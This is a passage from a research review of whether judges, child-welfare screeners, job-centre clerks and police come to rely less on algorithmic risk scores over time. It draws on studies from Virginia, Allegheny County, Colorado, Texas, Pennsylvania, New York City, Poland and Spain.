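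Stevenson and Doleac say the change affected too few defendants to measure its effect. It is therefore unlikely to explain most of the drop, since a judge would see the same ticked box on the cover sheet as before. Still, the clearest fall in the series came just when the rule changed. A slow decline between 2005 and 2013, while the cutoff was fixed, would have been more convincing evidence that judges used the scores less over time.

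In fiscal 2014, Virginia switched to a new version of the instrument that left out employment and marital status. Stevenson and Doleac found no change in incarceration, sentence length, racial disparities or reoffending when the state made the switch. The revision can't have caused the early drop, which came long before it, but cutoff estimates from before and after 2013 measure reliance on two different scores.

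Their other measure is the share of low-risk defendants who got diversion. Between 1998 and 2017, it gradually fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% in the later ones. This share measures how often judges' decisions agreed with the score, so it could fall even if judges relied on the score as much as before. The series also begins with the pilot circuits, which used a different version of the score.

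The drift looks less steady in other figures. Garrett and Monahan cite commission data showing that about 50% of eligible low-risk defendants received alternative sentences from 2005 to 2010, with little change from year to year. For fiscal 2016, they counted 1,433 of 3,396 people, or 42.2%. That is higher than the 35–40% Stevenson and Doleac report for the later years, so the two teams probably counted cases differently. If the commission's figures are right, judges' agreement with the scores stayed level for years after the jump at the cutoff had shrunk.

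Reliance could have fallen without a fall in agreement if judges were diverting more of the people who had no recommendation, and there is some sign that they were. In the 2019 paper, judges diverted 44% of people with a recommendation and 16% of those without, a gap of 28 percentage points. In fiscal 2016, the rates were 42% and 23%, a gap of 19 points. However, *Risk Assessment as Policy*, an article that discusses a risk tool used by immigration officers, gives different override rates for Stevenson and Doleac's study, perhaps from a later version. Those rates imply that judges diverted 43% of people with a recommendation and 27% of those without. The earlier gap would then be only 16 points, and the apparent narrowing would disappear.

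Stevenson and Doleac wrote in their 2019 abstract that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. They left this out of the abstract of the 2024 journal version, perhaps only to save space, and the online appendix contains no rolling estimates. The main conclusions in the 2024 abstract, that judges responded to the score and that public safety did not measurably improve, have firmer support than the decline does.

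If reliance did fall, Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges may have used the score more at first because it was new and training sessions reminded them to, or that they may have tried it and not found it useful. The second explanation is plausible because the score predicts reoffending only weakly. Its area under the curve was 0.579, where 0.5 is a random guess. A more complex model they built with extra information reached only 0.591, so a better formula would not have helped much.

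Judges who joined the bench later received little training on the nonviolent score. Garrett and Monahan found that it took up two of the 26 slides in a presentation for new judges. Judges who started years after the launch may never have relied on the score much, so turnover could explain some of the decline.

### What Virginia's judges told researchers

Between November 2017 and January 2018, Garrett and Monahan sent a survey to all 161 of Virginia's circuit court judges, and 85 replied. About half said they "always" or "almost always" considered the nonviolent score when sentencing drug and property offenders, and about a third said they usually did. Roughly half said they relied equally on the score and their own experience, while about a third said they relied mainly on experience.

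These answers can be consistent with cutoff estimates close to zero, because a judge can consider a score in every case and rarely change a sentence because of it. The judges who answered may also have been more interested in the score than those who didn't. The survey took place only once, more than 15 years after the statewide launch, so it can't show whether judges had considered the score more often in 2003.

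The survey suggests that few judges objected to prediction in principle. Eight in ten thought that the sentence for a drug or property crime should depend partly on the risk of another offence. In practice, though, the share of low-risk defendants that individual judges diverted ranged from 7% to 85% in fiscal 2016. Some of that range reflects small samples and differences in the cases, but a statewide average still describes few judges well.

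Many judges said a lack of good local alternatives to incarceration kept them from following the recommendation. Seven in ten rated the available options, such as drug treatment, as less than adequate, and three-quarters said that having more of them would change their sentencing. Garrett and Monahan also found that judges imposed more alternative sentences in districts with more mental health and drug treatment. A judge can therefore have a low diversion rate because there is nowhere to send people. One judge reported a 13-week wait for a first interview with local mental health services.

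## Did child-welfare screeners follow the same course?

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving its child-abuse hotline screeners risk scores in August 2016. According to a county-commissioned evaluation, the screeners then became better at choosing which families to investigate, but lost part of this gain within a year and a half. This resembles the patterns in Kentucky and Virginia. However, the evaluation measured how well the choices turned out, which can change even if screeners rely on the scores as much as before.

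### How the score enters the decision

Pennsylvania law requires counties to investigate every allegation that meets the state's definition of abuse. These made up about a fifth of Allegheny's calls in 2017. If the bruises in the earlier example counted as alleged abuse, the screener would have to send the call for investigation. The score matters for the other calls, which concern neglect, parents' drug use and similar risks, because the county can close them without an investigation.

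In the years that researchers have studied, the screener took the call and looked up the family in county records before running the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. For each child, the first version estimated the probability of another report and the probability that the county would remove the child from home. It converted both to the 20-point scale, and the screener saw only the household's highest score. The screener then recommended closing the report, sending someone to the home to learn more, or opening an investigation, and a supervisor made the final decision. If any child's removal score was 18 or higher, the display showed a "mandatory" screen-in, which made investigation the default unless a supervisor overrode it.

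Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, report that staff had three hours of training before the launch and that a call took 25 to 35 minutes on average, including the report to the supervisor. The screeners had access to all the records the software used, but not always the time to read them. They also had little chance to find out whether a score had been right. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, note that screeners did not normally learn what happened to a family after they made their recommendation.

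### A gain in accuracy that partly faded

*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) compared 31,190 children reported between January 2015 and July 2016 with 33,966 reported between December 2016 and May 2018. It excluded abuse allegations, where screeners had no discretion. It also excluded the tool's first four months, when the tool gave no score if the county had no record of any child on the call. Omitting those months matters because any effect of novelty should have been strongest then.

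Their main measure, which they called the accuracy of screen-ins, was the share of screened-in children whose investigators took further action, such as opening a case for services, or who were reported again within two months. Because of selective labels, the measure covers only families that the county investigated. Accuracy averaged 42.9% before the tool and 46.6% after it.

To study change over time, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince used an interrupted time series, which fits one straight line to the monthly figures before a policy and another to the figures after it. The policy's estimated effect is the jump between the lines when the policy starts and the change in slope.

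| Children | Jump at launch (points) | Monthly trend before | Monthly trend after | Change in trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.19 | −0.19 | −0.47 | −0.28 |
| White | +10.02 | +0.01 | −0.25 | −0.26 |
| Black | +8.05 | −0.26 | −0.58 | −0.32 |

The jump is large and statistically clear, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.2 to 13.2 points. The evidence of fading is much weaker. Accuracy fell by 0.47 points a month after the launch, but it had already been falling by 0.19 points a month before, so only the difference of 0.28 points a month counts as fading of the tool's effect. The confidence interval for that difference runs from a loss of 0.66 points a month to a gain of 0.10, so the effect may not have faded.

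On these estimates, the tool's effect *m* months after December 2016 was 10.19 − 0.28*m* points. By March 2018 (*m* = 15), the last month with usable data, the effect was about 6 points, or roughly 60% of the original gain. The confidence interval for the slope runs from a decline that would have left almost no effect by that month to an increase that would have raised it to nearly 12 points.

The 60% figure also assumes that accuracy would have kept falling at its old rate without the tool. Together, the estimates imply that accuracy was roughly 42% just before the launch, 51% in December 2016 and 44% in March 2018. If accuracy would otherwise have stayed at 42%, most of the gain had disappeared by March 2018, but if it would have fallen to 38%, as the old trend implies, more than half of the gain remained. It is unclear from the hotline's earlier history which would have happened. Between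 August 2013 and the end of 2014, before screeners had scores, accuracy fell by 0.66 points a month, faster than after the launch.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also concluded that the gain faded faster for Black children. After the launch, accuracy fell by 0.58 points a month for Black children and 0.25 for white children, but most of that difference existed before the launch. The monthly trend changed by almost the same amount for both groups, −0.32 points for Black children and −0.26 for white children, and the uncertainty around each change is about ten times the difference between them.

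The evidence is firmer that the average gain differed between Black and white children. After adjusting for the kinds of families reported, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that accuracy rose by 6.5 points for white children and did not change for Black children. They estimate that the tool and the policies introduced with it led to about 24 additional accurate screen-ins a month, almost all of white children.

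### Why accuracy is only indirect evidence

Investigators, not screeners, decide whether a case leads to further action. If they became stricter about opening cases, or services filled up, accuracy would fall even if screeners gave the score the same weight as before.

Some of the change in the accuracy trend could also have come from a change in how many children were screened in, even if screeners relied on the scores as much as before. The share screened in had been falling by 0.45 percentage points a month before the launch, and it was flat afterwards. When screeners become more selective, they tend to drop borderline families first, which raises accuracy among the families that remain. Once they stopped becoming more selective, accuracy no longer rose for this reason.

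The county also made two sudden changes that could have contributed to the jump at launch. It had required a home visit for most households with a child under 7, and it lowered that age to 4. It also gave screeners, who had mainly gathered information for supervisors, a larger role in recommending what to do. The hotline's monthly load rose from about 1,600 children to 1,900, which may have left less time for each call and could have contributed to the decline after launch.

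Staff turnover is a less likely explanation for the fall in accuracy of about seven points between December 2016 and March 2018. Eleven long-serving screeners handled many calls both before and after the launch, and their accuracy rose from 41.7% to 47.0%. Among the other screeners, a group whose membership changed, accuracy rose from 45.1% to 45.8%. This group's share of the children grew from 33% to 39%, but the two groups' accuracy after the launch differed by only about a point, so even a much larger shift in who took the calls would have lowered the average by a point at most.

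### What screeners did with wrong scores

A software fault provides more direct evidence of how much screeners relied on the scores. Until February 2019, some of the tool's database searches returned zero when the true value was higher. The displayed scores were often right or close, but the wrong ones were usually too low. Screeners did not know about the fault, but they could look up the correct records.

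De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with the correct ones. Their data cover 11,802 referrals (hotline reports, each of which may involve several children) from January 2015 to December 2017. Screeners sent about 45% of cases for investigation both before and after the tool's launch, but they chose different ones. Among cases whose correct score met the threshold for a mandatory screen-in, the screen-in rate rose from 58% to 71%.

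De-Arteaga and colleagues call this increase "sharp and persistent", and their data run for 17 months after the launch. The screen-in rate for the highest-risk families measures reliance more directly than accuracy does, because it doesn't depend on what investigators later decide. That rate showed no obvious decline during most of the period when accuracy slipped. This is evidence against a rapid loss of reliance, although it comes from a graph of rates over time, not a formal test of the trend.

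When the displayed score was wrong, screeners only partly followed it. They and their supervisors sent 66% of cases for investigation when the display showed a mandatory screen-in, compared with 57% when that flag was an error. They also relied on more than the displayed score. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose true score was higher for investigation, and around 30% of the rest.

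Screeners had the caller's account and the family's actual history, and may have decided on that basis without noticing that the score was wrong. Cheng and Chouldechova later found that screeners corrected more for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high. Among referrals with the same displayed score and similar allegations, screeners were 12 percentage points more likely to investigate if the score was too low, but about 4 points less likely if it was too high. Perhaps they find it easier to spot dangers the score missed, or would rather investigate needlessly than overlook a child at risk.

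A result from De-Arteaga and colleagues raises doubts about how much the displayed score caused the rise from 58% to 71%. Among cases that should have had the mandatory flag, screeners investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the score was more than 12 points too low. If the display had caused the rise, the investigation rate should not have risen for families whose displayed scores were too low.

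Those families may have been more serious cases in other ways, since the fault did not affect families at random. Or something else in 2016 may have led screeners to investigate more high-risk families in general. De-Arteaga and colleagues saw no change in county policy around the launch, but Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince list several policy changes that came in with the tool. The persistent 71% may therefore be due only partly to the displayed score, and partly to the screeners' new role or the attention the tool drew to family history.

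### Experienced and newer screeners

If screeners drift back to old habits, those who formed their habits before the tool existed should rely on it least. Cheng and Chouldechova tested something close to this with 28,736 referrals from December 2016 to December 2019. They compared 11 senior screeners, who had worked at the hotline before and after the tool's launch, with 16 junior screeners who started after the launch and 49 temporary or occasional screeners.

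Among referrals with similar allegations and families, each extra point on the displayed score was associated with a rise in the chance of investigation of about 0.8 percentage points for senior screeners and 1.1 for junior screeners. From a score of 1 to a score of 20, the total rise was about 15 percentage points for seniors and 21 for juniors. Seniors also sent a larger share of referrals to investigation at every score. At the average score of 13, their rate was about 6 percentage points higher than the juniors'.

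The difference in slope is small, but it fits the idea that people with their own way of judging cases give a score less weight. The temporary screeners fit this idea less well, because their decisions followed the score no more closely than the seniors' did, even though many of them had little experience of screening without the tool.

These figures measure agreement with the score, and juniors may simply have paid closer attention to a family's past contacts with the county, which feed into it. Supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes gave more complex cases to experienced staff. Because Cheng and Chouldechova pooled all three years, their comparison can't show whether any screener changed between 2017 and 2019.

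Turnover among judges may have reduced reliance on Virginia's score, but turnover among Allegheny's screeners could increase reliance on theirs. As juniors replace retiring senior screeners, the hotline's average agreement with the score should rise slightly, which could hide a decline among the screeners who stay.

### The later version and its defaults

In November 2018, the county replaced the original model with one built by a method called LASSO, which drops predictors that add little. The new model predicts only whether a child will be removed from home within two years. The county also changed what screeners see. If the score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, the display reads "High Risk Protocol" and gives no number. The recommendation is to investigate, and a supervisor must explicitly approve closing the report.

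The county also added a default for low-risk reports. From November 2018, the display recommended closing a report if the score was below 10 and every child was over 11. Designers expected this default to cover only about 4% of referrals at first. In October 2019, the county extended it to scores up to 12 in households with no child aged 6 or younger. Screeners can still investigate these families without special approval.

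Cheng and Chouldechova's figures for February to December 2019 give a partial view of screening after the county fixed the software fault. Each extra point on the displayed score was associated with an increase of 1.9 percentage points in the chance of investigation, compared with 0.6 percentage points between December 2016 and July 2018, after the same adjustments. The increase per point was therefore about three times as large in the tool's third and fourth years as in its first two.

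That doesn't mean reliance tripled, because correct scores match the records that screeners read for themselves, so fixing the fault would have raised agreement even if nobody used the tool. The new model and defaults probably contributed too. Still, if screeners had been relying on the score less and less, we would expect agreement to fall.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) evaluated the later version in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*. They compared about 20,000 children reported between late October 2019 and March 2021 with the pre-tool group of about 31,000 they had used in 2019. The later group was about 2 percentage points more likely to be screened in, almost entirely because of families under the high-risk default. The share of investigated children whose families the county accepted for services was 8 percentage points lower.

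Screeners' reliance on the score can't explain all of that 8-point fall, because the share also fell for abuse allegations, which the county investigates regardless of the score. Investigators' standards, the available services or the cases themselves must have changed, so the fall alone doesn't show a further loss of accuracy.

The 2023 evaluation cannot show whether the tool's effect faded, because it compares two averages instead of tracking the effect over time. A 17-month average can be the same whether an effect is growing, steady or shrinking. More than three years separate the two groups. In that time the county changed the model, the defaults and other policies, and COVID-19 arrived within months of the start of the later period. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince warn that they cannot fully separate the tool's effects from those of the other policies, or tell what would have happened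 without the pandemic. None of these Allegheny studies covers screening decisions made after March 2021.

### Racial disparities

Rittenhouse and colleagues used referrals from 2010 to 2020 to study whether the tool changed the gap between Black and white children. They used difference-in-differences to compare screen-in rates for the two groups before and after August 2016, and found no obvious sign that the gap was already changing before then. Two of the three researchers built the tool under contract with the county.

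Before the tool, referrals involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. The tool narrowed this gap by 2.0 points, or 19%. Among referrals with the same score and similar allegations, the gap was 5.9 points before the tool and narrowed by 2.7 points, or 46%. The gap narrowed most among the highest-risk referrals, by 8.8 points, or 83%. Most of these referrals fell under the default to investigate, so the default probably caused much of the narrowing.

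The results also help explain why the 2019 evaluation found better accuracy only for white children. Rittenhouse and colleagues' graphs suggest that the tool led screeners to investigate more high-risk white families. The share of investigated white families who had a case opened rose by 3.5 percentage points, while the share for Black families did not clearly change. Choosing more serious cases among white families would narrow the racial gap in investigations and raise accuracy for white children.

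Rittenhouse and colleagues do not say whether children were better off as a result. Their estimates are averages over more than four years after the launch, so the effect on the racial gap probably did not disappear within a few months, but it could have shrunk gradually.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

The strongest evidence on child-welfare scores comes from a randomised trial reported by Grimon and Mills (2025) in *Better Together*. It covered 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For about half of households, chosen at random, the teams could look up a score, much like Allegheny's, for the risk that a child would be removed from home within two years. The software showed no score for the other households. Households that were reported again stayed in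 the same group.

There was no default and no penalty for ignoring the score. The teams wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

Grimon and Mills judged the results by hospital records, which do not depend on child-welfare staff's decisions. Children in the scored group had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, although the difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). By comparison, children whom the county removed from home during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children.

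Yet the teams investigated no more families overall, and no more of the families with high scores. Grimon and Mills found that the teams instead shifted investigations, at all levels of the score, towards children who were more likely to come to harm. Counting only how often high scores led to investigations would have missed this change. Notes from the meetings suggest that, with the family's history already summarised, the teams talked more about who lived in the home and what had changed recently. If that is right, workers can rely on a score, and children can benefit, without workers' decisions matching the score more often.

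Grimon and Mills also describe a trial of a similar tool at another agency, by Fitzpatrick and colleagues. That trial found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, but the pandemic disrupted it. Whether screeners saw the score also depended on the team and day, so a family reported again could move from the unscored group to the scored one. These problems made the trial too imprecise to detect effects on children.

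The Colorado trial gives a limited test of whether the score's benefit fades. Grimon and Mills split the children into four equal groups by the date of their first report. The reduction in harm was similar in the first three groups, which cover roughly the first year, and absent in the fourth. The workers may have lost interest in the score, but Grimon and Mills point to a simpler explanation. Children who entered the trial late had less time to make hospital visits before the data ended. The estimates for each group are also imprecise. They are compatible with a steady benefit for a year, but a year is much shorter than the five years over which Kentucky's gain in non-financial release shrank.

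## Does reliance always fall, or does it sometimes stay low or stay high?

Reliance on a risk score doesn't always start high and then fall. Most of the judges interviewed in Pennsylvania ignored the state's sentencing tool, while officials in Poland and Spain accepted nearly every result their software produced. In New York City, judges' agreement with a bail recommendation fell by a few points over three years, possibly for reasons unrelated to reliance. The closest match to Kentucky's decline was in a Texas county, where the effect seems to have lasted only about two months.

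### A two-month effect in Texas

On January 14, 2013, Travis County, which includes Austin, began scoring most people booked into its jail. Apart from a pilot in the preceding months, it had never used a research-based score. A pretrial officer interviewed each defendant and added up points for age, missed court dates, earlier jail terms, employment, housing and drug use. The total put the defendant in a low, moderate or high risk group. If the officer favoured release, the judge received a recommendation but was free to ignore it.

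The county had not publicised the exact date, so people booked just before and just after it should have been similar. Sloan and colleagues found that the policy raised non-financial release by 3 to 5 percentage points, from a base of a little under two-thirds. The share of defendants held for more than two days fell by about 3 points. These averages include the roughly one in five defendants who got no score, so the effect on those with a score was probably closer to 4 to 6 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation. When Sloan and colleagues repeated the analysis using each of 910 earlier dates as a false start date, about 98% of the estimates for non-financial release were smaller than the real one.

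Sloan and colleagues' evidence that the effect faded is weaker, because their main method measures only the jump in January 2013. They also tracked release rates in two-month periods, adjusting for defendants' characteristics and each court's trend. Non-financial release was higher for about two months and then returned to its old level. They call this evidence suggestive. The county introduced scores everywhere at once, leaving no unscored courts for comparison, and the adjustments they list don't include the time of year, so a seasonal rise in early 2013 could look like a brief effect of the policy.

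Hostility to risk scores probably doesn't explain the fading. In a 2017 survey that Sloan and colleagues cite, 70% of Texas judges supported pretrial risk scores or did not oppose them. Judges and pretrial staff were trained around the time of the launch. Sloan and colleagues suggest that judges may have lost interest once the training and the novelty wore off, as Stevenson and Doleac suggest for Virginia. Pretrial officers may also have contributed. They decided when to recommend release, so if they became more cautious after the first weeks, releases would have fallen even if judges gave each recommendation the same weight.

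### Pennsylvania judges who ignored the tool

Pennsylvania's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument seems to have had no initial effect that could decline. In 2010 the state legislature ordered its sentencing commission to develop the tool, which reached the courts in July 2020. It uses age, gender, criminal record and the current offence to score each defendant from 0 to 18 for the risk of a new conviction within three years of release.

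The sentencing form shows judges the words "Additional Information" for low-risk and high-risk defendants and "NA" for everyone else, but never the score itself. The commission hoped that the words would prompt the judge to order a presentence report, usually a probation officer's account of the defendant's background. The report might show that the defendant was a good candidate for an alternative sentence.

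An earlier version of the tool showed the score and how the defendant compared with others. Between 2017 and 2019, the commission received more than 100 public testimonies, most of them strongly opposed to the tool, and critics argued that it would reinforce racial bias. The commission removed the most controversial features one at a time. With the remaining version, judges could see that a defendant was unusual, but not whether the defendant was unusually safe or dangerous.

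For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five counties, along with probation officers and commission staff. Only two of the judges regularly checked the tool's recommendation, and neither could remember it ever affecting the decision to order a report. The commission's analysis also found that the tool had not changed how often judges ordered reports.

The judges most often said the tool was not useful. They already had settled habits, such as ordering a report in every trial case, only in serious cases, or almost never, and none wanted to change. Nearly half found the reports themselves unhelpful, because in many counties a judge could learn the same things by talking to the defendant. A report could also take 60 days or more, and one judge refused to keep a defendant in jail for another eight weeks because of a computer program.

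Others knew too little about the tool to use it. Several asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation appeared on the form. One could not believe that the county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. The commission had planned six months of training, but its staff told Pruss that the pandemic had disrupted it.

About half the judges also worried that a formula would ignore the defendant's humanity. Some were concerned about racial bias, or thought that experienced judges did better on their own. Pruss argues that distrust was a secondary reason, because a slim majority supported using risk scores at some stage of a criminal case. Only one of the four judges who strongly advocated other risk tools regularly consulted this one. Some counties' presentence reports already included a more detailed assessment from the same Ohio family of tools as Travis County's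 bail score, and one of the four preferred it.

Only 17% of the 86 judges Pruss approached took part. They were probably more familiar with risk tools than average, since some judges declined because they knew nothing about this one. Use across the state may therefore have been even lower than the interviews suggest. The interviews can't show what judges did in the first weeks, but the commission's figures make a large early effect unlikely. Pennsylvania's experience is much less informative about how judges would respond to a score they could see.

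### Slow drift in New York City

New York City's Criminal Justice Agency has made release recommendations since the 1970s. In late 2019, the agency and the mayor's office introduced a new version of its score, which runs from 0 to 25. A higher number means a better chance that the defendant will return to court. Depending on the score and the charge, the agency recommends release on recognizance, recommends against it, or advises the judge to consider all options. The judge, prosecutor and defence lawyer receive the result before the first hearing.

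Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, compared recommendations with decisions in 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. The agency recommended release on recognizance in 88% of them. The table shows how often judges followed those recommendations.

| Charge | City, 2021 | City, 2023 | Queens, 2021 | Queens, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 31% | 30% | 38% | 27% |
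| Nonviolent felony | 54% | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Misdemeanour | 84% | 82% | 86% | 78% |

Agreement fell slightly across the city and sharply in Queens, but on Staten Island it rose from 26% to 35% for violent felonies. Citywide agreement for violent felonies fell by one percentage point, but it fell somewhat more for particular charges: from 49% to 47% for assault, 31% to 27% for burglary, and 14% to 10% for weapons. The overall fall was smaller probably because the mix of cases shifted towards charges, such as assault, for which judges grant release more readily.

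The figures for 2021 to 2023 do not cover the new score's first year, when agreement seems to have fallen further. Goh and colleagues cite earlier research on violent felonies, which found that judges followed 44% of recommendations for release in early 2020, before the pandemic reached the courts in mid-March, and 33% in the last three months of that year. We would expect an 11-point fall followed by little change if judges had paid attention to a new score and then lost interest, but the pandemic also disrupted the courts that year, and judges were working under a new bail law. The 2019 revision may not have seemed very new to them either, because the earlier version of the score had been around for decades.

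Another change in the law makes the later decline hard to interpret. In 2022, the state told judges to consider three more factors in every case: past violations of protection orders, any history of using or possessing guns, and whether the current allegations involved serious harm. A judge who followed this instruction might release fewer people while giving the score the same weight as before.

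Goh and colleagues count supervised release as a departure from the recommendation, although the defendant pays nothing. When the agency recommended release on recognizance for people charged with violent felonies, judges granted it in 30% of cases and set bail or ordered detention in 41%. Nearly all of the remaining 29% must have received supervised release. By the standard used for Kentucky, about 59% of these defendants got non-financial release. If judges moved some people from release on recognizance to supervised release between 2021 and 2023, agreement would have fallen without any return to cash bail.

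Goh and colleagues caution that they can't tell whether judges looked at the recommendations at all. Judges can agree with a recommendation without relying on it. For nonviolent felonies, Bronx judges followed 72% of recommendations to release, the highest rate in the city, but only 67% of recommendations against release, compared with 91% to 97% in the other boroughs. Judges who relied heavily on the score would tend to follow both kinds of recommendation, so the Bronx figures better fit a general preference for release. Queens judges may have become stricter with everyone, but the yearly comparison can't show whether they did because it covers only recommendations to release.

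Judges also seem to have weighed defendants' histories for themselves. Among people recommended for release, judges were far less likely to release those with no current address than those with stable housing, and less likely to release those with criminal records than those without, although the score already counts both factors. This double counting accounts for part of a racial gap in release rates. In violent felony cases with a recommendation to release, judges released 43% of white defendants and 26% of Black defendants. The 17-point gap shrank to 9 points when Goh and colleagues adjusted for criminal history, housing and other differences.

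Poor predictions probably didn't cause the low agreement. The score's area under the curve was 0.796 for cases from 2022 and 2023, much better than the 0.579 for Virginia's sentencing score. Of the people recommended for release and then released, 90% attended every court date.

### Near-total acceptance in Poland and Spain

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. A clerk interviewed each person and chose answers from fixed lists, including a list of 22 possible main obstacles to finding work. The software converted these answers and the person's registration details into points and then a profile. About two-thirds of people were in the second profile, which had the most help available, and about 30% were in the third, which had very little. The profile was used like a risk score,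 but it was not a statistical prediction, because the labour ministry had set the points without analysing who went on to find work.

Clerks could reject the profile, but they rarely did. *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, reports early statistics showing that clerks rejected it in just under 1% of cases. Later research put the share below 4%. The two figures may not count the same thing and aren't a yearly series, but neither suggests that clerks ever rejected many profiles.

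Clerks rarely overrode the profiles, although in a government evaluation 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. AlgorithmWatch attributes the low override rate mostly to a lack of time, and also to clerks' fear of trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The rules made it difficult to change a person's category, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society. Clerks had to justify a profile only if it differed from the software's.

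The override rate probably understates how often clerks disagreed. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, found that even staff who were critical of the software were reluctant to overrule it and worked around it instead. A clerk who expected an unsuitable profile could choose different answers in the questionnaire to get the profile they wanted, which would then count as an acceptance in the records.

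In Spain, police use a system called VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a current or former partner. The interior ministry launched it in 2007 everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. In the version used from 2019, an officer marked each of 35 warning signs as present or absent, and the software assigned one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". The level determined the woman's protection, which ranged from occasional discreet checks by officers at the lowest levels to an alarm button at the highest.

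Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that officers kept the software's risk level in 95% of cases. The figure comes from a single study published in 2014. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* takes the figure from the same study, so it isn't independent evidence.

The rules also inflate the figure, because officers could raise the risk level but not lower it. If officers thought the level was too low in 5% of cases and too high in another 10%, they would agree with the software in only 85% of cases but keep its result in 95%.

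Eticas reports yearly figures for risk levels but not for overrides. The share of active cases at the lowest level fell from 68% in 2015 to 45% in 2021, and the share at medium risk rose from 6% to 12%. Officers may have raised scores more often, but changes in the questionnaire or in the cases women reported could have had the same effect.

Better evidence is hard to get. Eticas never received the data it requested from the ministry. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that the government had not released comprehensive data on how well the system worked and had refused an outside audit of the algorithm. The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the government announced a major overhaul in January 2025. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción no 1 2025 de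 la SES* (2025) then set new police procedures for a second version, VioGén-2. The 95% figure is evidence of high acceptance around 2014, but it doesn't show whether that acceptance lasted.

Eticas concludes that officers in Spain were handing their decisions over to the system. Researchers call this automation bias, a tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. That may be true, but a high acceptance rate alone can't establish it, because officers may have checked the results and agreed. The behaviour of clerks in Poland fits the definition better, because they often lacked the time to check. But many of them thought the profiles were useless, so excessive faith in the software can't fully explain what they did.

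Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign in their review that judges rely too much on risk scores, and they cite the decline in Virginia as a reason to worry less about automation bias. Most of their evidence comes from American courts. Poland's job centres are a reason not to draw the same conclusion about public agencies.

### Why clerks and police officers may override less than judges

The most obvious difference is the effort an override takes. Judges in Virginia could ignore a recommendation for diversion without giving a reason, and judges in Pennsylvania didn't have to look at the form. Polish clerks had to justify a change, and Spanish officers could not lower a risk level at all. Allegheny County's child-abuse hotline is closer to the Polish arrangement, since only a supervisor can override the default for the highest scores. Investigations of families with those scores rose, and the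 rise did not obviously fade early on.

Time pressure doesn't always increase reliance. Polish clerks accepted profiles partly because they were short of time, and Eticas cites research suggesting that Spanish officers relied more on the software when the pandemic increased their workload. But Kentucky's judges decided on bail within minutes and still departed from the recommendation in a large share of cases. Perhaps people in a hurry choose whatever takes the least effort, which for a clerk was accepting the profile already on the screen and for a Kentucky judge may have been setting the usual few hundred dollars of bail.

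Officials may also expect blame for different things. Polish clerks feared having to defend an override to a supervisor. In Spain, a court ruling in September 2020 gave officers a reason to be careful about going below the software's risk level (del Pozo Pérez, 2023). A woman had reported her husband and asked for a protection order. The software rated her risk as low, but the officers recorded it as "unappreciated" without further inquiries. The court held the interior ministry liable for failing to protect her properly. It is unclear how the officers could lower the rating if the rules forbade it. The ruling came too late to explain the 95% acceptance rate reported in 2014.

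Professional standing probably matters too. Judges expect to decide for themselves, and one told Pruss they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot," while police officers and job-centre clerks answer to supervisors. But independence alone doesn't explain why the Pennsylvania judges ignored the risk tool, since most of them said they complied with the state's sentencing guidelines, which also limit their discretion.

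All these contrasts are only suggestive. The judges had high standing, could override easily and had no supervisor checking each decision. The clerks differed on all three points, worked in another country and made a different kind of decision. The figures also aren't equivalent, because the Texas study measures reliance, while the Polish and Spanish figures measure only agreement.

Comparisons within one system avoid some of these problems. *How Context Matters*, a study of Poland's job-centre system, concludes that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all affect how well staff oversee the software. AlgorithmWatch reports that many job centres treated the computer's profile as final, while others used it as one part of a broader assessment. These offices had the same software and national rules, so local management and working conditions probably explain some of the difference.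 Yearly override rates for each office would be a much better test than comparing Polish clerks with American judges.

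## Do people lose trust in a score as they gain experience with it?

Officials with the same rules and software may still rely on a score differently because of what they notice while using it. A judge may stop thinking about the score once training is over, find that it repeats information already in the file, or lose trust in it when a defendant scored as low-risk commits a new offence. Each of these could reduce reliance, but each would produce a different pattern in the judge's decisions.

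Experience doesn't generally reduce reliance. In experiments with repeated advice, people usually come to rely more on an adviser they find to be right and less on one they find to be wrong. When they never learn the right answer, their reliance hardly changes.

### When the novelty wears off

Judges may rely on a score more while it is new and their training is recent, as Stevenson and Doleac suggest for Virginia and Sloan and colleagues for Travis County. If this explains the decline, reliance should fall within weeks or months regardless of the score's accuracy, and it should recover when officials get new training or a new version of the score.

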